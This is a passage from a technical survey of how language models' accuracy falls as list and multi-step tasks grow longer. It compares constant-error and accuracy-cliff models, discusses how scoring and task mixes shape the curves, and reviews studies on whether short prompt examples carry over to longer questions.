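Reversing a list doesn't require such a count. Once a model has written the last item, it can step back from each item to the one before, so it could do better at reversal than at these questions. But Zhang and colleagues found that the models were also unreliable when the question gave a position relative to another item, which is closer to stepping back through a list.

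Reasoning helped the bigger models a lot. When Qwen3.6-35B-A3B could write up to 256 tokens before answering, its average accuracy over forward and backward questions rose from 63% to 94%, with most of the gain on backward questions. Models with 2 and 4 billion parameters gained little or nothing. Reasoning might also help a larger model with a full reversal, for example if it numbers the items and then writes them in descending order. GPT-3 gained little from similar steps in 2022, but it had only a few examples to imitate and no training in reasoning.

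## What shape does the decline take, and where is the transition point?

Some decline is unavoidable as lists grow, because a longer list has more places to go wrong. Falling accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that a model handles each item any worse. Testing for that requires comparing the observed decline with the decline that a small, fixed error rate per item would produce.

### The constant-error model

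The constant-error model is the formula already given for exact-match accuracy, pⁿ, with the same per-item accuracy p at every list length. It also assumes that a language model never corrects a mistake. Setting pⁿ equal to a chosen success rate s and taking logarithms gives the item count at which accuracy reaches that rate:

n = ln(s) / ln(p).

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and call the result, rounded up, the horizon length. For real models, they measure it as the first step at which average accuracy drops below s, which they set to 50% unless they state otherwise. In a list task, the horizon length is the transition point.

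With p at 0.99, the 50% point is at about 69 items, and with p at 0.999 it is at about 693. When p is close to 1, the 50% point is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so a model that makes a tenth as many errors reaches it at lists about ten times as long. On four-item lists, the two models would score 96.1% and 99.6%, a gap that could easily go undetected in a test with 100 lists.

The choice of threshold also matters. With p at 0.99, accuracy falls to 80% at about 22 items, long before it falls to 50%. The philosopher Toby Ord applied the same model to AI agents in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), and showed that the 80% point always comes at about 0.32 times the 50% point, whatever the value of p. This ratio gives a quick test of the decline's shape. A higher ratio means that accuracy is falling more steeply than a constant error rate allows, which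 is what "accuracy cliff" means here, and a lower ratio means that the decline is gentler.

### The letter-concatenation scores

The scores that Zhou and colleagues reported for lists of 4 to 12 words are a convenient first test. Taking the nth root of each one gives the per-item accuracy that would produce it:

| Words in the list | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.958 | 0.985 |
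| 6 | 0.940 | 0.980 |
| 8 | 0.917 | 0.977 |
| 10 | 0.912 | 0.973 |
| 12 | 0.909 | 0.975 |

The inferred error rate under chain-of-thought prompting more than doubles, from 4.2% per word on four-word lists to 9.1% on twelve-word lists. If the error rate were constant, every number in a column would be the same. At the four-word rate, the model would have got about 60% of the twelve-word lists right, but it got 31.8%. The 80% and 50% accuracy points, at roughly 4.6 and 8 words (a ratio of 0.57), are also closer together than they would be with a constant error rate.

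Least-to-most prompting comes closer to a constant error rate per word. At a constant rate, its four-word score would imply 83% accuracy at twelve words, and the model scored 74%. The gap is slightly too large to be explained by chance in the choice of lists, but it is much smaller than the gap under chain of thought. This makes sense because least-to-most prompting keeps each step about the same size.

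With chain-of-thought prompting, most of the drop in accuracy comes before lists reach eight words, and the change between eight and twelve words is small enough to be chance. These scores therefore rule out a decline at a constant rate, but they don't show a collapse. They also don't show that the model got worse at finding last letters, since most of its known mistakes were in joining the letters.

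### An accuracy cliff in five newer models

*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured the decline on much longer inputs and with stronger models: GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude 4 Sonnet, and the Pro and Flash versions of Gemini 2.5. None had access to code or other tools.

The study used three tasks. In the letter replacement task, the model replaces each letter with the next one in a short alphabet, and the alphabet's last letter with A. With the letters A to D, "ADBAA" becomes "BACBB". In the addition task, the model adds two numbers with the same number of digits. The third task uses operator strings, which are made of the symbols I, X, Y and Z and come from quantum mechanics. The model multiplies two of these strings position by position using a fixed table, and tracks one overall factor of 1, −1, i or −i.

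There were 19 accuracy curves, one for each combination of model and task, counting different alphabet sizes and a more lenient way of marking the operator strings separately. The constant-error model fitted all of them badly. Accuracy stayed near 100% for short inputs and then fell faster than pⁿ can.

Hou and colleagues measured the width of the drop as the number of items between the 80% and 20% accuracy points, divided by the number of items at the 50% point. Under the constant-error model, this ratio is exactly 2, whatever the error rate. Their 19 curves had ratios from 0.61 to 1.55, so all were steeper than a constant error rate allows, though some only moderately.

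To describe the curves, they let the error rate depend on the length of the input. With a constant rate b per item, accuracy is exp(−bn), which is the same as pⁿ with p = exp(−b). They then multiply the rate by a factor a for every item after the first, so that it becomes b·aⁿ⁻¹, and accuracy becomes

A = exp(−b·n·aⁿ⁻¹).

If a is 1, this is the constant-error model again. If a is even slightly above 1, the rate eventually grows large. Take b = 0.001 and a = 1.05:

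| Items | Accuracy with a = 1.05 | Accuracy with a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | 98% |
| 50 | 58% | 95% |
| 70 | 13% | 93% |
| 80 | 2% | 92% |

The 50% point drops from 693 items to about 53. This example is slightly steeper than any curve in the study, where fitted values of a ranged from 1.003 to 1.10.

The paper gives two definitions of the characteristic length at which accuracy collapses, and they can disagree badly. One is the length at which accuracy is 50%. The other is a formula, 1 + ln(1/b)/ln(a), which gives the length at which the error rate b·aⁿ⁻¹ reaches 1. In the example, that is about 143 items. Accuracy there would be exp(−143), or effectively zero, so 143 is no use as a guide to how long a list the model can handle. Fortunately, the lengths that Hou and colleagues report for each model use the 50% definition. Here are most of them, with a 13-letter alphabet for letter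 replacement and the strict marking for operator strings:

| Model | Letter replacement | Addition | Operator strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 167 | – | – |
| Grok 4 | 55 | 73 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 344 | 89 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 16 | 244 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 79 | 32 |

The models rank differently on different tasks. Grok 4 handled strings more than three times as long as Claude 4 Sonnet could in the letter replacement task, but less than a third as long in the addition task. A single number for how many steps a model can manage would therefore be misleading, because the transition point depends on both the model and the task. The transition point also varies with the size of the alphabet. Under the same rule, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached its 50% point at 12 letters with a four-letter alphabet and at 19 with all 26. Smaller alphabets produce more repeated letters, so the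 cause may be the same difficulty with repetition that affects copying.

All these lengths depend on the prompt format. Each prompt contained ten problems, so a model working on 20-letter strings had to write 200 letters in one reply. With one problem per prompt, the transition points might well be higher.

The evidence for a cliff is stronger than the evidence for this particular formula. Hou and colleagues also fitted three other two-parameter curves. A stretched exponential fit best on 14 of the 19, and their own formula fit best on three. The 50% points differ by at most 15% between the four formulas, but the choice matters more for extrapolating to longer lists or interpreting a and b.

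### What has to go wrong for a cliff to appear

The exact-match accuracy curves show that the chance of a first mistake per item is higher in longer inputs. Hou and colleagues conclude that errors at different positions are not independent, but the curves don't quite establish this, because the chance of a first mistake could be higher without one error causing another. An answer counts as an exact match only if every item is right, so accuracy depends on the chance of getting each item right when everything before it is right, and mistakes after the first can't lower the score any further.

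Self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier errors lead it to make more, therefore can't by itself cause a sharp drop in accuracy on a single list with exact-match scoring. But it could have contributed in this study, because an error in one of the ten answers might have affected the next.

Hou and colleagues also tested more directly whether the error rate per step grows with length. They split operator strings into pieces, sent each piece to the model in a separate prompt, and then had the model combine the results. If the error rate were constant, splitting would not improve accuracy, since two halves would both be right with probability pⁿᐟ² × pⁿᐟ² = pⁿ. If the rate grows with length, splitting should improve it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 50% point rose from about 80 positions to 136 with two pieces and 155 with three. Gemini 2.5 Flash did not benefit in the same way under strict marking, partly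 because it often made mistakes when combining correct pieces.

Hou and colleagues also model the cliff mathematically, using an idea from the physics of magnets in which success at one position influences success at the others through random links. The model produces a cliff only because they assume that the links stay equally strong as positions are added. Physicists normally make each link weaker as the system grows, and with that scaling the cliff disappears. Hou and colleagues present the model as a description and leave the mechanism open.

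### A benchmark that reports constant decay

In *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion about the shape of the decline. They ran 6,000 trials on five older models without reasoning training: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and a DeepSeek chat model. The questions required 5 to 50 steps, in multiples of five, with 40 trials for each model at each length.

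In one task, the model tracks a 3×3 grid of numbers through a series of rotations, shifts and swaps. In another, it tracks seven variables, each holding a different digit, as instructions change them. In the last, it tracks alliances and rivalries among ten agents, where each new relationship can imply others that it also has to update.

Chapra and colleagues fitted the constant-error model to each set of results and report that it works throughout, explaining more than 90% of the variation in accuracy on the grid and variable tasks. Their own scores for Claude suggest a more mixed verdict:

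| Steps | Grid, observed | Grid, fitted (p = 0.929) | Variables, observed | Variables, fitted (p = 0.987) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.5% | 69% | 97.5% | 94% |
| 10 | 25% | 48% | 90% | 88% |
| 20 | 7.5% | 23% | 67.5% | 77% |
| 30 | 10% | 11% | 57.5% | 68% |
| 40 | 7.5% | 5% | 57.5% | 59% |
| 50 | 10% | 2.5% | 55% | 52% |

The constant-error curve fits the variable-task scores well, given that 40 trials leave an uncertainty of up to about 16 points either way. It fits the grid task poorly, because Claude's accuracy drops much faster than the curve at first and then stops falling, staying between 7.5% and 20% from 20 steps onwards. When the ten grid-task scores are taken alone, the curve explains only about a quarter of their variation. Chapra and colleagues expected the constant-error formula to be too optimistic about long tasks, but at 50 steps it predicts only a quarter of the accuracy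 that Claude achieved.

DeepSeek's scores on the variable task are even further from the fit. The fitted p of 0.955 implies 79% accuracy at five steps, but the model scored 37.5% there and 52.5% at 20 steps. The fitted curve puts the transition point at 15 steps, while the observed accuracy starts below 50% at the shortest length, rises above it once, and drops below it again. When accuracy crosses the threshold more than once, a researcher has to state whether the transition point is the first length below the threshold or the length after which accuracy stays below it. With 40 trials per length, neither is well determined.

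For the alliance task, Chapra and colleagues calculate that accuracy for Claude, the best model, falls to 50% at about 4.7 steps. But the shortest questions they tested had five steps, and Claude got only 35% of those right, so the 4.7 figure is an extrapolation from the formula rather than a measured result.

### Right answers from wrong steps

Part of the flat tail on the grid task may come from answers that were right by luck. Models in this benchmark must write out the state after every step, and a program compares each state with the correct one. Across the whole benchmark, 14.5% of right final answers came after at least one wrong step.

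Claude's share of lucky answers was 8% on the variable task and 21% on the grid task, or about 15 grid answers. At 25 steps or more, Claude gave 31 right grid answers, while the fitted curve predicts about 18. The lucky answers could explain all of the roughly 13 extra right answers if most of them came from these longer questions.

On the alliance task, more than half of the right answers from Claude and Gemini followed a wrong step, though Claude had only 25 right answers to examine and Gemini only 13. The final question is how one agent regards another, which has few possible answers, so a guess has a fair chance of being right. Chapra and colleagues checked 20 of the right answers that followed a wrong step by hand and found none in which the model had taken a valid alternative route. Some wrong steps may still be slips that the model later corrected, so some of these answers may not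 have been guesses.

Tasks with a short answer can have a floor that accuracy never falls below, however long the list, because a model can sometimes guess correctly. A pⁿ curve has no such floor and falls toward zero as the list grows. Guessing helps much less in letter concatenation and reversal, because the answer covers the whole list. A model that guessed one missing letter at random would be right about one time in 26, and the chance shrinks quickly with each further letter it had to guess.

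### What averaging hides

A flat tail can also appear when some questions are easier than others. Suppose that at every length, half the lists contain easy items, with p at 0.99, and half contain hard ones, with p at 0.90. Average accuracy is about 63% at 10 items and 34% at 40. The inferred per-item accuracy rises from 0.954 to 0.974, even though p stays the same for each kind of item, because nearly all the hard lists have failed by 40 items and the remaining successes come from the easy ones.

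This effect matters most for varied tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the research organisation METR measured each task's length by how long a person would need. It found that the length at which AI agents succeeded 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than the length at which they succeeded 50% of the time. A constant error rate would make it about three times shorter, so accuracy fell more gradually than it would at a constant rate. Ord had already noted in 2025 that a mix of easier and harder tasks could produce such a curve even if the error rate within each task was constant.

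Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves the stronger result that a gentle curve is compatible with an error rate that falls, stays constant or even rises during each task, depending on how much the tasks differ. According to Zhao, Ord has since concluded that agents' error rates fall as a task goes on, but Zhao argues that the curves can't support this conclusion.

If the mix of easy and hard lists is the same at every length, averaging over them can make a decline more gradual but not steeper. Averaging therefore can't explain the sharp drops in Hou and colleagues' curves or the falling per-item accuracy in letter concatenation, but it may well explain Claude's grid scores.

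Testing the model on each list more than once would help separate the two causes. Suppose a model gets half of all 20-item lists right. If it has a 50% chance on every list, it will get a list right twice in two attempts about 25% of the time. If it always solves half of the lists and never solves the rest, it will do so 50% of the time. Zhao shows how to use this agreement between attempts to recover the underlying error rate, if the attempts are independent and lists of different lengths vary in difficulty in the same way.

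A sharp drop in accuracy on long lists may occur because items near the end are harder than those near the start, or because every item is harder when the list is long, including the first few. Both would produce the same accuracy curve. Zhao tested this by giving two open reasoning models the same problem at two lengths and checking only the first steps, which both versions shared. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps lowered average accuracy on those shared steps. Much of the effect came from the longer lookup lists in the prompt. A model can therefore do worse from the very beginning of a long problem, before it has had time to lose its place.

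### How scoring can make a smooth decline look sudden

Exact-match scoring magnifies small changes in per-item accuracy. Suppose per-item accuracy slips by a tenth of a percentage point for every item added to the list:

| Items | Per-item accuracy | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 90% |
| 20 | 98% | 67% |
| 30 | 97% | 40% |
| 40 | 96% | 20% |
| 50 | 95% | 8% |

Per-item accuracy falls by 4 points and exact-match accuracy by 82, though both are measured on the same answers. A reader who saw only the exact-match scores might think the model had lost the ability to do the task, when it still handled 19 out of 20 items correctly.

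The same thing happens when the list length is fixed and the models improve. On 30-item lists, models with per-item accuracies of 90%, 95%, 98% and 99% would score about 4%, 21%, 55% and 74%. This effect is part of a debate about "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with a measure that gives partial credit for nearly correct answers, which turned the sudden jumps into smooth improvement. The survey objects that such a measure is a poor test of reasoning because it rewards wrong answers that look like the right one, such as a sum with one wrong digit.

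Partial credit doesn't always remove a jump. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) rescored three text-writing tasks with several measures that give partial credit, and the jumps remained under all of them. It left out two tasks that involve rearranging or repeating words, because those measures count matching words and are meaningless there. List tasks avoid this problem because the correct items can be counted, as long as the method allows for a dropped item shifting the items after it. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends using a continuous score before claiming a sudden change.

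Exact-match scoring only partly explains cliffs in accuracy. The constant-error curve pⁿ already includes the full effect of scoring, so a decline steeper than pⁿ must come from per-item accuracy that is lower on longer lists, even if only slightly. In the table above, a constant 99% per-item accuracy would still give 61% at 50 items. Scoring alone accounts for the drop from 99% to 61%, and falling per-item accuracy accounts for the further drop to 8%. Plotting the nth root of accuracy against list length separates the two effects, because the line is flat if the error rate is constant.

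### When the problem itself has a transition

In some tasks, the nature of the questions changes at a certain size, regardless of who answers them. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies one such task. The model reads statements that pairs of variables are equal, such as a1 = a2 and a2 = a3, and decides whether two given variables must be equal. In this example, a1 and a3 must be equal because the two statements link them through a2.

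The researchers included each possible statement with the same probability, which they varied. Random networks built this way have two known thresholds. With n variables, a single large group of connected variables starts to form when the probability passes 1/n, and nearly all the variables are connected once it passes ln(n)/(n − 1). For 144 variables, these thresholds correspond to about 72 and 358 statements. The longest chains occur near the lower threshold, where the large group is barely connected. Adding more statements creates shortcuts, which make the chains shorter.

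DeepSeek-V3.2, running without reasoning, erred most often near the upper threshold, where its error rate passed 80%. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 never exceeded 3.5% at this size, and its errors peaked closer to the lower threshold, where the chains are longest. R1's error rate rose with chain length, from about 0.04% for three statements to 0.78% for seven.

The peak in errors may mark the point at which the right answers change from mostly no to mostly yes, with no change in what the model can do. Zheng and colleagues conclude instead that the complexity of the network overwhelms the non-reasoning model. But an error rate above 80% on yes-or-no questions is much worse than guessing, so the model must have favoured one answer. DeepSeek-V3.2 was wrong on 4.4% of pairs linked by a single statement, 58% of pairs two statements apart and about 85% of pairs three apart. The right answer for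 all these pairs is yes, so the model was mostly answering no unless it could find the pair in a statement. Near the upper threshold, almost every pair is connected but few are directly linked, so answering this way is wrong nearly every time.

A researcher could mistake such a shift for a cliff. If every possible statement has a 1% chance of being included and only the number of variables grows, a large connected group starts to form at about 100 variables, and nearly all variables are connected by about 650. A model with one fixed habit could go from mostly right to mostly wrong between those sizes. Researchers can check for this by keeping the kind of question constant as the size grows, for example by comparing only pairs with the same chain length and balancing the yes and no answers.

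In the same study, DeepSeek-R1 made more errors when it answered ten questions in a row about one set of statements than when it answered a single question. Hou and colleagues' use of batches of ten may therefore have lowered the transition points they reported.

The rules of letter concatenation and reversal have no comparable threshold, so an abrupt drop in accuracy on these tasks is more likely to come from the model or the software around it. For example, a limit on output length may explain the zeros in the number-copying tests.

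## Do easier or harder examples in the prompt change the decline?

In most of the tests described so far, the examples in the prompt were short solved lists and the questions used longer lists, so each extra word made a question both longer and less like the examples. Separating these two effects requires varying the length of the examples too.

### A grid of example length against question length

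Suppose a researcher tests letter concatenation with examples of 4, 8 or 12 words and questions of 4, 8 or 12 words. That gives nine combinations, in which the examples are easier than the question, harder than it, or matched to it:

| | 4-word question | 8-word question | 12-word question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-word examples | matched | easier | easier |
| 8-word examples | harder | matched | easier |
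| 12-word examples | harder | harder | matched |

If the model has learned the rule, the length of the examples should make no difference, so the three scores in each column should be about equal. Scores can still fall from left to right, because a model that applies the rule with 98% accuracy per item would score about 92%, 85% and 78% in the three columns, whichever examples the prompt contained.

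If the model only imitates the examples, accuracy in each column should be highest where the examples are as long as the question, and drop as they get longer or shorter. The model might stop after four letters on a 12-word list if the examples have 4 words, or keep adding letters after the end of a 4-word list if they have 12.

The useful comparison is therefore down a column, but most studies report only the top row, where a decline fits both accounts.

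Equal scores down a column wouldn't prove that the examples taught the rule, because the model may have known it already. Adding a row with no examples would help check this. Long examples could also raise scores in every column because each one demonstrates more lookups. A 12-word example contains as many as three 4-word examples.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, use a measure that suits this grid. It takes accuracy on hard questions with easy examples (E), with hard examples (H) and with no examples (U), and calculates

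share of the benefit recovered = (E − U) / (H − U).

If accuracy on 12-word lists were 20% with no examples, 50% with 4-word examples and 60% with 12-word examples, the 4-word examples would give 75% of the improvement that the 12-word examples give.

On four sets of science, mathematics and general-knowledge questions, Hase and colleagues found that easy examples usually gave 70% to 100% of the improvement on hard questions that hard examples gave. They supplied the examples in several ways, including in the prompt and through further training. In the mathematics set, easy problems took two or three steps and hard ones took 6 to 11. These questions differ from one another far more than lists of words do, and the benefit may shrink when the gap in difficulty is large enough. Still, examples clearly don't have to match a question's difficulty to be useful.

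The measure stops working when examples barely affect accuracy, because its denominator approaches zero. This could happen in letter concatenation, where some models do about as well with an instruction alone as with examples.

### Examples that carried over to longer questions

The models in the studies below date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models have since overtaken them. The scores show how those older models used examples and may not describe current models.

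*Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* uses a coin-flip task. A coin starts heads up, each of several people either flips it or leaves it alone, and the model has to predict whether it is still heads up. The answer depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even, a property called parity.

The solved examples in the prompt had three or four steps and gave the state of the coin after each person's turn. The steps were numbered, counting down to 1, to show how many remained. With these examples, a LaMDA model with 128 billion parameters produced correct solutions of up to 20 steps. The researchers plot its accuracy without listing the scores, and describe it as "highly nontrivial" at these lengths.

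Fine-tuning was much less effective. The researchers trained models with 244 million to 64 billion parameters on strings of 0s and 1s, then tested them on strings of up to 40 digits. Accuracy was nearly perfect at the training lengths but dropped beyond them, and larger models did no better. In another version, every string had 30 digits and only the number of 1s varied. Models trained on strings with 10 to 20 ones scored 100% within that range and did no better than guessing outside it.

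Training the models on written steps didn't solve the problem either. On strings longer than those in training, they got even the early steps wrong, although the training data had included many steps at those positions. When the researchers hid every token that the current step didn't need, the models handled longer strings perfectly. The extra tokens had kept the models from attending to the right place in the input.

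Combining the two methods, by fine-tuning the model on prompts that contained solved examples, gave the best results on coin flips. The error rate per step then stayed roughly constant through the solution, as in the constant-error model.

The combined method did not succeed on every task. In a second task, the model had to follow a short program that changes the values of true-or-false variables. The model was weak at this before fine-tuning, and including examples in the fine-tuning prompts helped little on longer programs. A more artificial wording of the coin-flip prompt also gave poor results. The researchers suggest that the combined method works when the model can already do the task reasonably well from examples alone.

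Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning*, tried to write examples that a model could not misread. (They are a different group from the one behind least-to-most prompting.) For example, they point out that in the sum 182 + 376, 2 + 6 carries nothing and 8 + 7 carries 1. A model shown only this could infer that digits carry when their sum is above 9, or that the second column always carries. In their method, algorithmic prompting, the examples therefore show how to work out every carry. They also copy the unused digits into each new step, so the model can always take the last digit instead of looking for one whose position changes.

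They tested the method on code-davinci-002, the main model in the least-to-most study. Lengths in this table are digits in the answer or, for parity, digits in the list:

| Task | Solved examples | Longest example | Test length | Algorithmic prompt | Best other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3 | 5 | 19 | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| Subtraction | 6 (2 were additions) | 5 | 14 | 65.6% | 16.7% |
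| Multiplication | 2 | 6 | 7 | 79.7% | 5.5% |
| Parity | 2 | 8 | 20 | 95.0% | 50.0% |

The multiplication test goes only one digit beyond the longest example, so it provides little evidence about longer questions. The addition and parity results are much stronger evidence. Accuracy on parity was still around 80% for lists of up to 30 digits, whereas with the other prompts it fell to chance at about five digits, which is shorter than the longest example. Tests stopped at the lengths where the prompt and solution filled the model's 8,000-token limit, so the length at which the method would have failed is unknown.

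Zhou, Nova and colleagues also checked whether the model was following the procedure in the examples. When they put a mistake into every calculation step of the addition examples, accuracy fell to nearly zero, but mistakes in only a few steps did little harm. Every sum with a correct final answer also had correct intermediate steps. A model that only copied the examples' layout and relied on what it already knew about addition would not have been so sensitive to consistent mistakes.

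The remaining errors came mostly from copying. The model never got a single-column sum wrong, but in more than half of the failed additions it miscopied the unused digits of the second number. The first error in a solution tended to come early, when the most digits were left to copy. So a model can learn a procedure from short examples and still become less accurate on longer questions, because each step requires more copying.

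The most direct test on letter concatenation is in *Skills-in-Context* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2023). The prompt first defines two skills, putting the words into a list and finding the last letter of a word. It then gives short worked examples that name the skill used at each step. For "apple, banana", the solution puts both words in a list, adds "e" and then "a" to a list of results, and gives the answer as "e a".

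On lists of 12 words, ChatGPT scored 100% with this prompt and 72.5% with an ordinary chain of thought. It also scored 100% when a language model wrote the skill descriptions. Chen and colleagues credit the improvement to showing the skills alongside examples of how to combine them.

The answer format may also explain part of the gain. The solution rewrites the list of results after every word, much as least-to-most prompting restates the string so far. It also leaves a space between the letters, so the model never has to merge them into one string, the step where most mistakes in earlier studies occurred. The choice of model also matters, because ChatGPT scored 72.5% with an ordinary chain of thought, roughly twice code-davinci-002's score at the same length.

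### Towers of blocks

*Chain of Thoughtlessness?* reaches a much more negative conclusion. Its main test is Blocksworld, a planning puzzle in which a hand moves one block at a time until the blocks match a goal. In the simplest version, every block starts on the table and the goal is a single tower in a given order. The model only has to find the bottom block and add the others in turn. Each added block takes two moves, so a 20-block tower takes 38.

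The researchers wrote prompts that ranged from very general to very specific. One explained what makes a plan valid in any puzzle of this formal type. Another showed how to solve any Blocksworld problem by putting every block on the table and then building the required towers. The stacking prompt, the narrowest of those listed below, covered only single towers built from the table and gave examples with two and three blocks.

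The test towers had 3 to 20 blocks. Overall accuracy on 261 of these simplest problems was as follows:

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| No examples, "let's think step by step" | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| Tower examples, answers only | 8.8% | 18.0% | 15.7% |
| Explanation of valid plans | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| Method for any Blocksworld problem | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
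| Stacking prompt | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

The stacking prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy from 3.8% to 59.3%, but the benefit faded as towers grew taller than those in the examples. Accuracy also dropped with height under the other prompts. The researchers conclude that the models were matching patterns in the examples rather than learning a general procedure.

They write that only the most specific prompt came anywhere near the full improvement, but their scores support this only in part. With the prompt that gives a method for any Blocksworld problem, GPT-4 reached 51.3%, and Claude 3 Opus did better than it did with the stacking prompt. With 261 problems, each score near 50% is uncertain by about six points either way, so GPT-4's eight-point gap between the two prompts may be partly due to chance.

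The decline with height is also hard to interpret without examples of taller towers. A model that had learned the procedure and handled each block correctly 95.3% of the time would fall from 87% accuracy on three-block towers to 38% on 20-block ones. With equal numbers of problems at each height, its average would be about 59%. GPT-4's real decline may have been steeper, but an overall score of 59.3% and a fading benefit don't by themselves rule out a learned procedure.

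The researchers also had the models answer each question five times with the stacking prompt and kept the most common plan. This lowered GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy from 40.6% to 24.5% and raised Claude's slightly, from 24.5% to 26.4%. Across the prompts they tried, most questions produced five different plans, so the final choice was often random.

### Letters and coins in the same study

*Chain of Thoughtlessness?* also tests GPT-4-Turbo on much longer versions of two tasks from Wei and colleagues. The letter test had 800 questions, 40 at each length from 1 to 20 words, and its worked examples had one, two and three words. The main coin-flip test had 1,120 questions about 1 to 28 people, and its worked examples had one, two and three people.

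The study includes two variants of the letter task. One asks for the last vowel of each word, and the other is the variant with changing letter positions described earlier. Accuracy over all lengths was as follows:

| Prompt | Coin flips | Last letters | Last vowels | First letter, second letter, etc. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 56.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% | 1.8% |
| No examples, "let's think step by step" | 95.7% | 52.5% | – | – |
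| Worked examples | 98.9% | 51.1% | 27.0% | 26.0% |
| Worked examples with errors | 96.8% | 48.2% | – | – |

In last-letter concatenation, the worked examples did no better than a simple request to think step by step, and examples with errors did almost as well as correct ones. GPT-4-Turbo seems not to have needed the examples to learn the rule, and it was writing out the steps that improved accuracy.

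The model scored about the same overall when it had no examples to imitate, which weakens the case that accuracy fell because it was imitating short examples. The researchers still treat the decline as a failure to learn from examples, because accuracy on long lists fell back to the level of answers given without intermediate steps.

Among the wrong answers, those written with a chain of thought needed fewer single-letter changes to become correct, even on long lists, and tended to contain the right letters in the wrong order or number. The researchers take this to mean that the examples changed only the style of the output. But the same pattern would appear if the model found the right letters but made mistakes joining them, as the models in earlier studies did.

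The two variants are a better test of learning from examples, since a model is less likely to have practised them. Worked examples raised accuracy on both, to 27% and 26%, but it stayed far below accuracy on last letters. In one printed answer to the variant with changing positions, the model was given examples of one and two words and then had to apply the rule to "Analy Daniel", where the correct answer is "aa". It took the first letter of "Analy" and the second of "Daniel", then went back to "Analy" for a third letter and kept alternating until it had "aaaiye". The model made this error because the examples had not made clear to it where to stop, not because the question was longer than the examples.

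The coin-flip results are the strongest sign in this study that a method can carry over to longer questions. With worked examples, GPT-4-Turbo made no mistakes on questions with up to four people and only occasional ones after that. When the researchers extended the test to 75 people, accuracy first dipped below 90% at 31 people, about ten times the length of the longest example, and then fell more noticeably. They note that the task requires little beyond counting the flips. As with last letters, the model did nearly as well thinking step by step without examples, so the examples may have contributed little.

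A further test used arithmetic expressions with 1 to 29 operations, in which every intermediate result was a single digit. GPT-4-Turbo scored 24.1% with no examples, 56.1% with step-by-step reasoning, and 50.4% with worked examples. Telling the model that every intermediate result would be a single digit raised the score with worked examples to 69.3%.

The researchers then gave five models all 118 possible one-step problems of this kind, and every model solved all of them. They conclude that accumulating errors can't explain the failures on long expressions, because the models make no errors on individual steps. This doesn't quite follow, because in a long expression the model also has to find the innermost brackets and copy out the rest of the expression after each step. The addition results from Zhou, Nova and colleagues show that a model can do every small sum correctly and still fail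 by miscopying digits.

### Easier examples against harder ones

All of these studies used examples shorter than most of the questions. In *NATURAL PLAN*, Zheng, Mishra and colleagues (2024) compared shorter examples with longer ones, but on trip planning, a task quite unlike letter concatenation. The model receives a list of cities, the number of days to spend in each, some fixed dates and the available direct flights, and has to find the only order of cities that works.

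The five solved trips in each prompt all had two fewer cities than the test trip, or all had two more. The five GPT and Gemini models were generally more accurate with the shorter examples, but GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash did better with the longer ones on trips of five to eight cities.

This result fits neither simple explanation of the grid. If the models had learned the rule, the length of the examples should not have mattered. If they were only imitating, examples two cities too short should have done about as much harm as examples two cities too long. Zheng, Mishra and colleagues suggest that models have trouble using hard examples. That would explain why shorter examples generally worked better, but not why longer ones worked better for two of the models.

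These trip-planning results may not carry over to list tasks. Adding a word to a list adds one simple step, but adding a city multiplies the number of possible routes. Three cities have 6 possible orders and ten have 3,628,800. Overall, GPT-4 solved only 31.1% of trips and Gemini 1.5 Pro 34.8%. At ten cities, every model scored below 5%, which leaves little room for one kind of example to do better than another.

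The number of examples had a clearer effect. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 2.7% of trips with one example and 39.9% with 800. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash did best with 20 examples and got worse with more.

### Up to a hundred examples

In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) tested how adding examples to the prompt, up to 100, affects performance on nine tasks. The study collected 1.89 million test answers from each of four models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE. The test questions came either from the same random process as the examples or from increasingly different versions of it.

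In one reversal task, the model only has to decide whether one string of made-up symbols is the reverse of another, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy. At the largest shift, questions averaged 567 characters, compared with 86 for questions that matched the examples.

More examples generally helped, and the best average scores mostly came with 50 or 100. Reversal remained difficult, with a best average of 61%, reached with 100 examples and a chain of thought. GPT-4o's highest score on reversal was 77%. Accuracy also fell more on reversal than on any other task as the test questions became less like the examples.

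De Wynter also replaced the instructions with random words, so the model had to work out the task from the examples alone. It could do this for parity, where the best average was 80%, the same as with normal instructions. For reversal the best average was 51%, no better than guessing, even with 100 examples.

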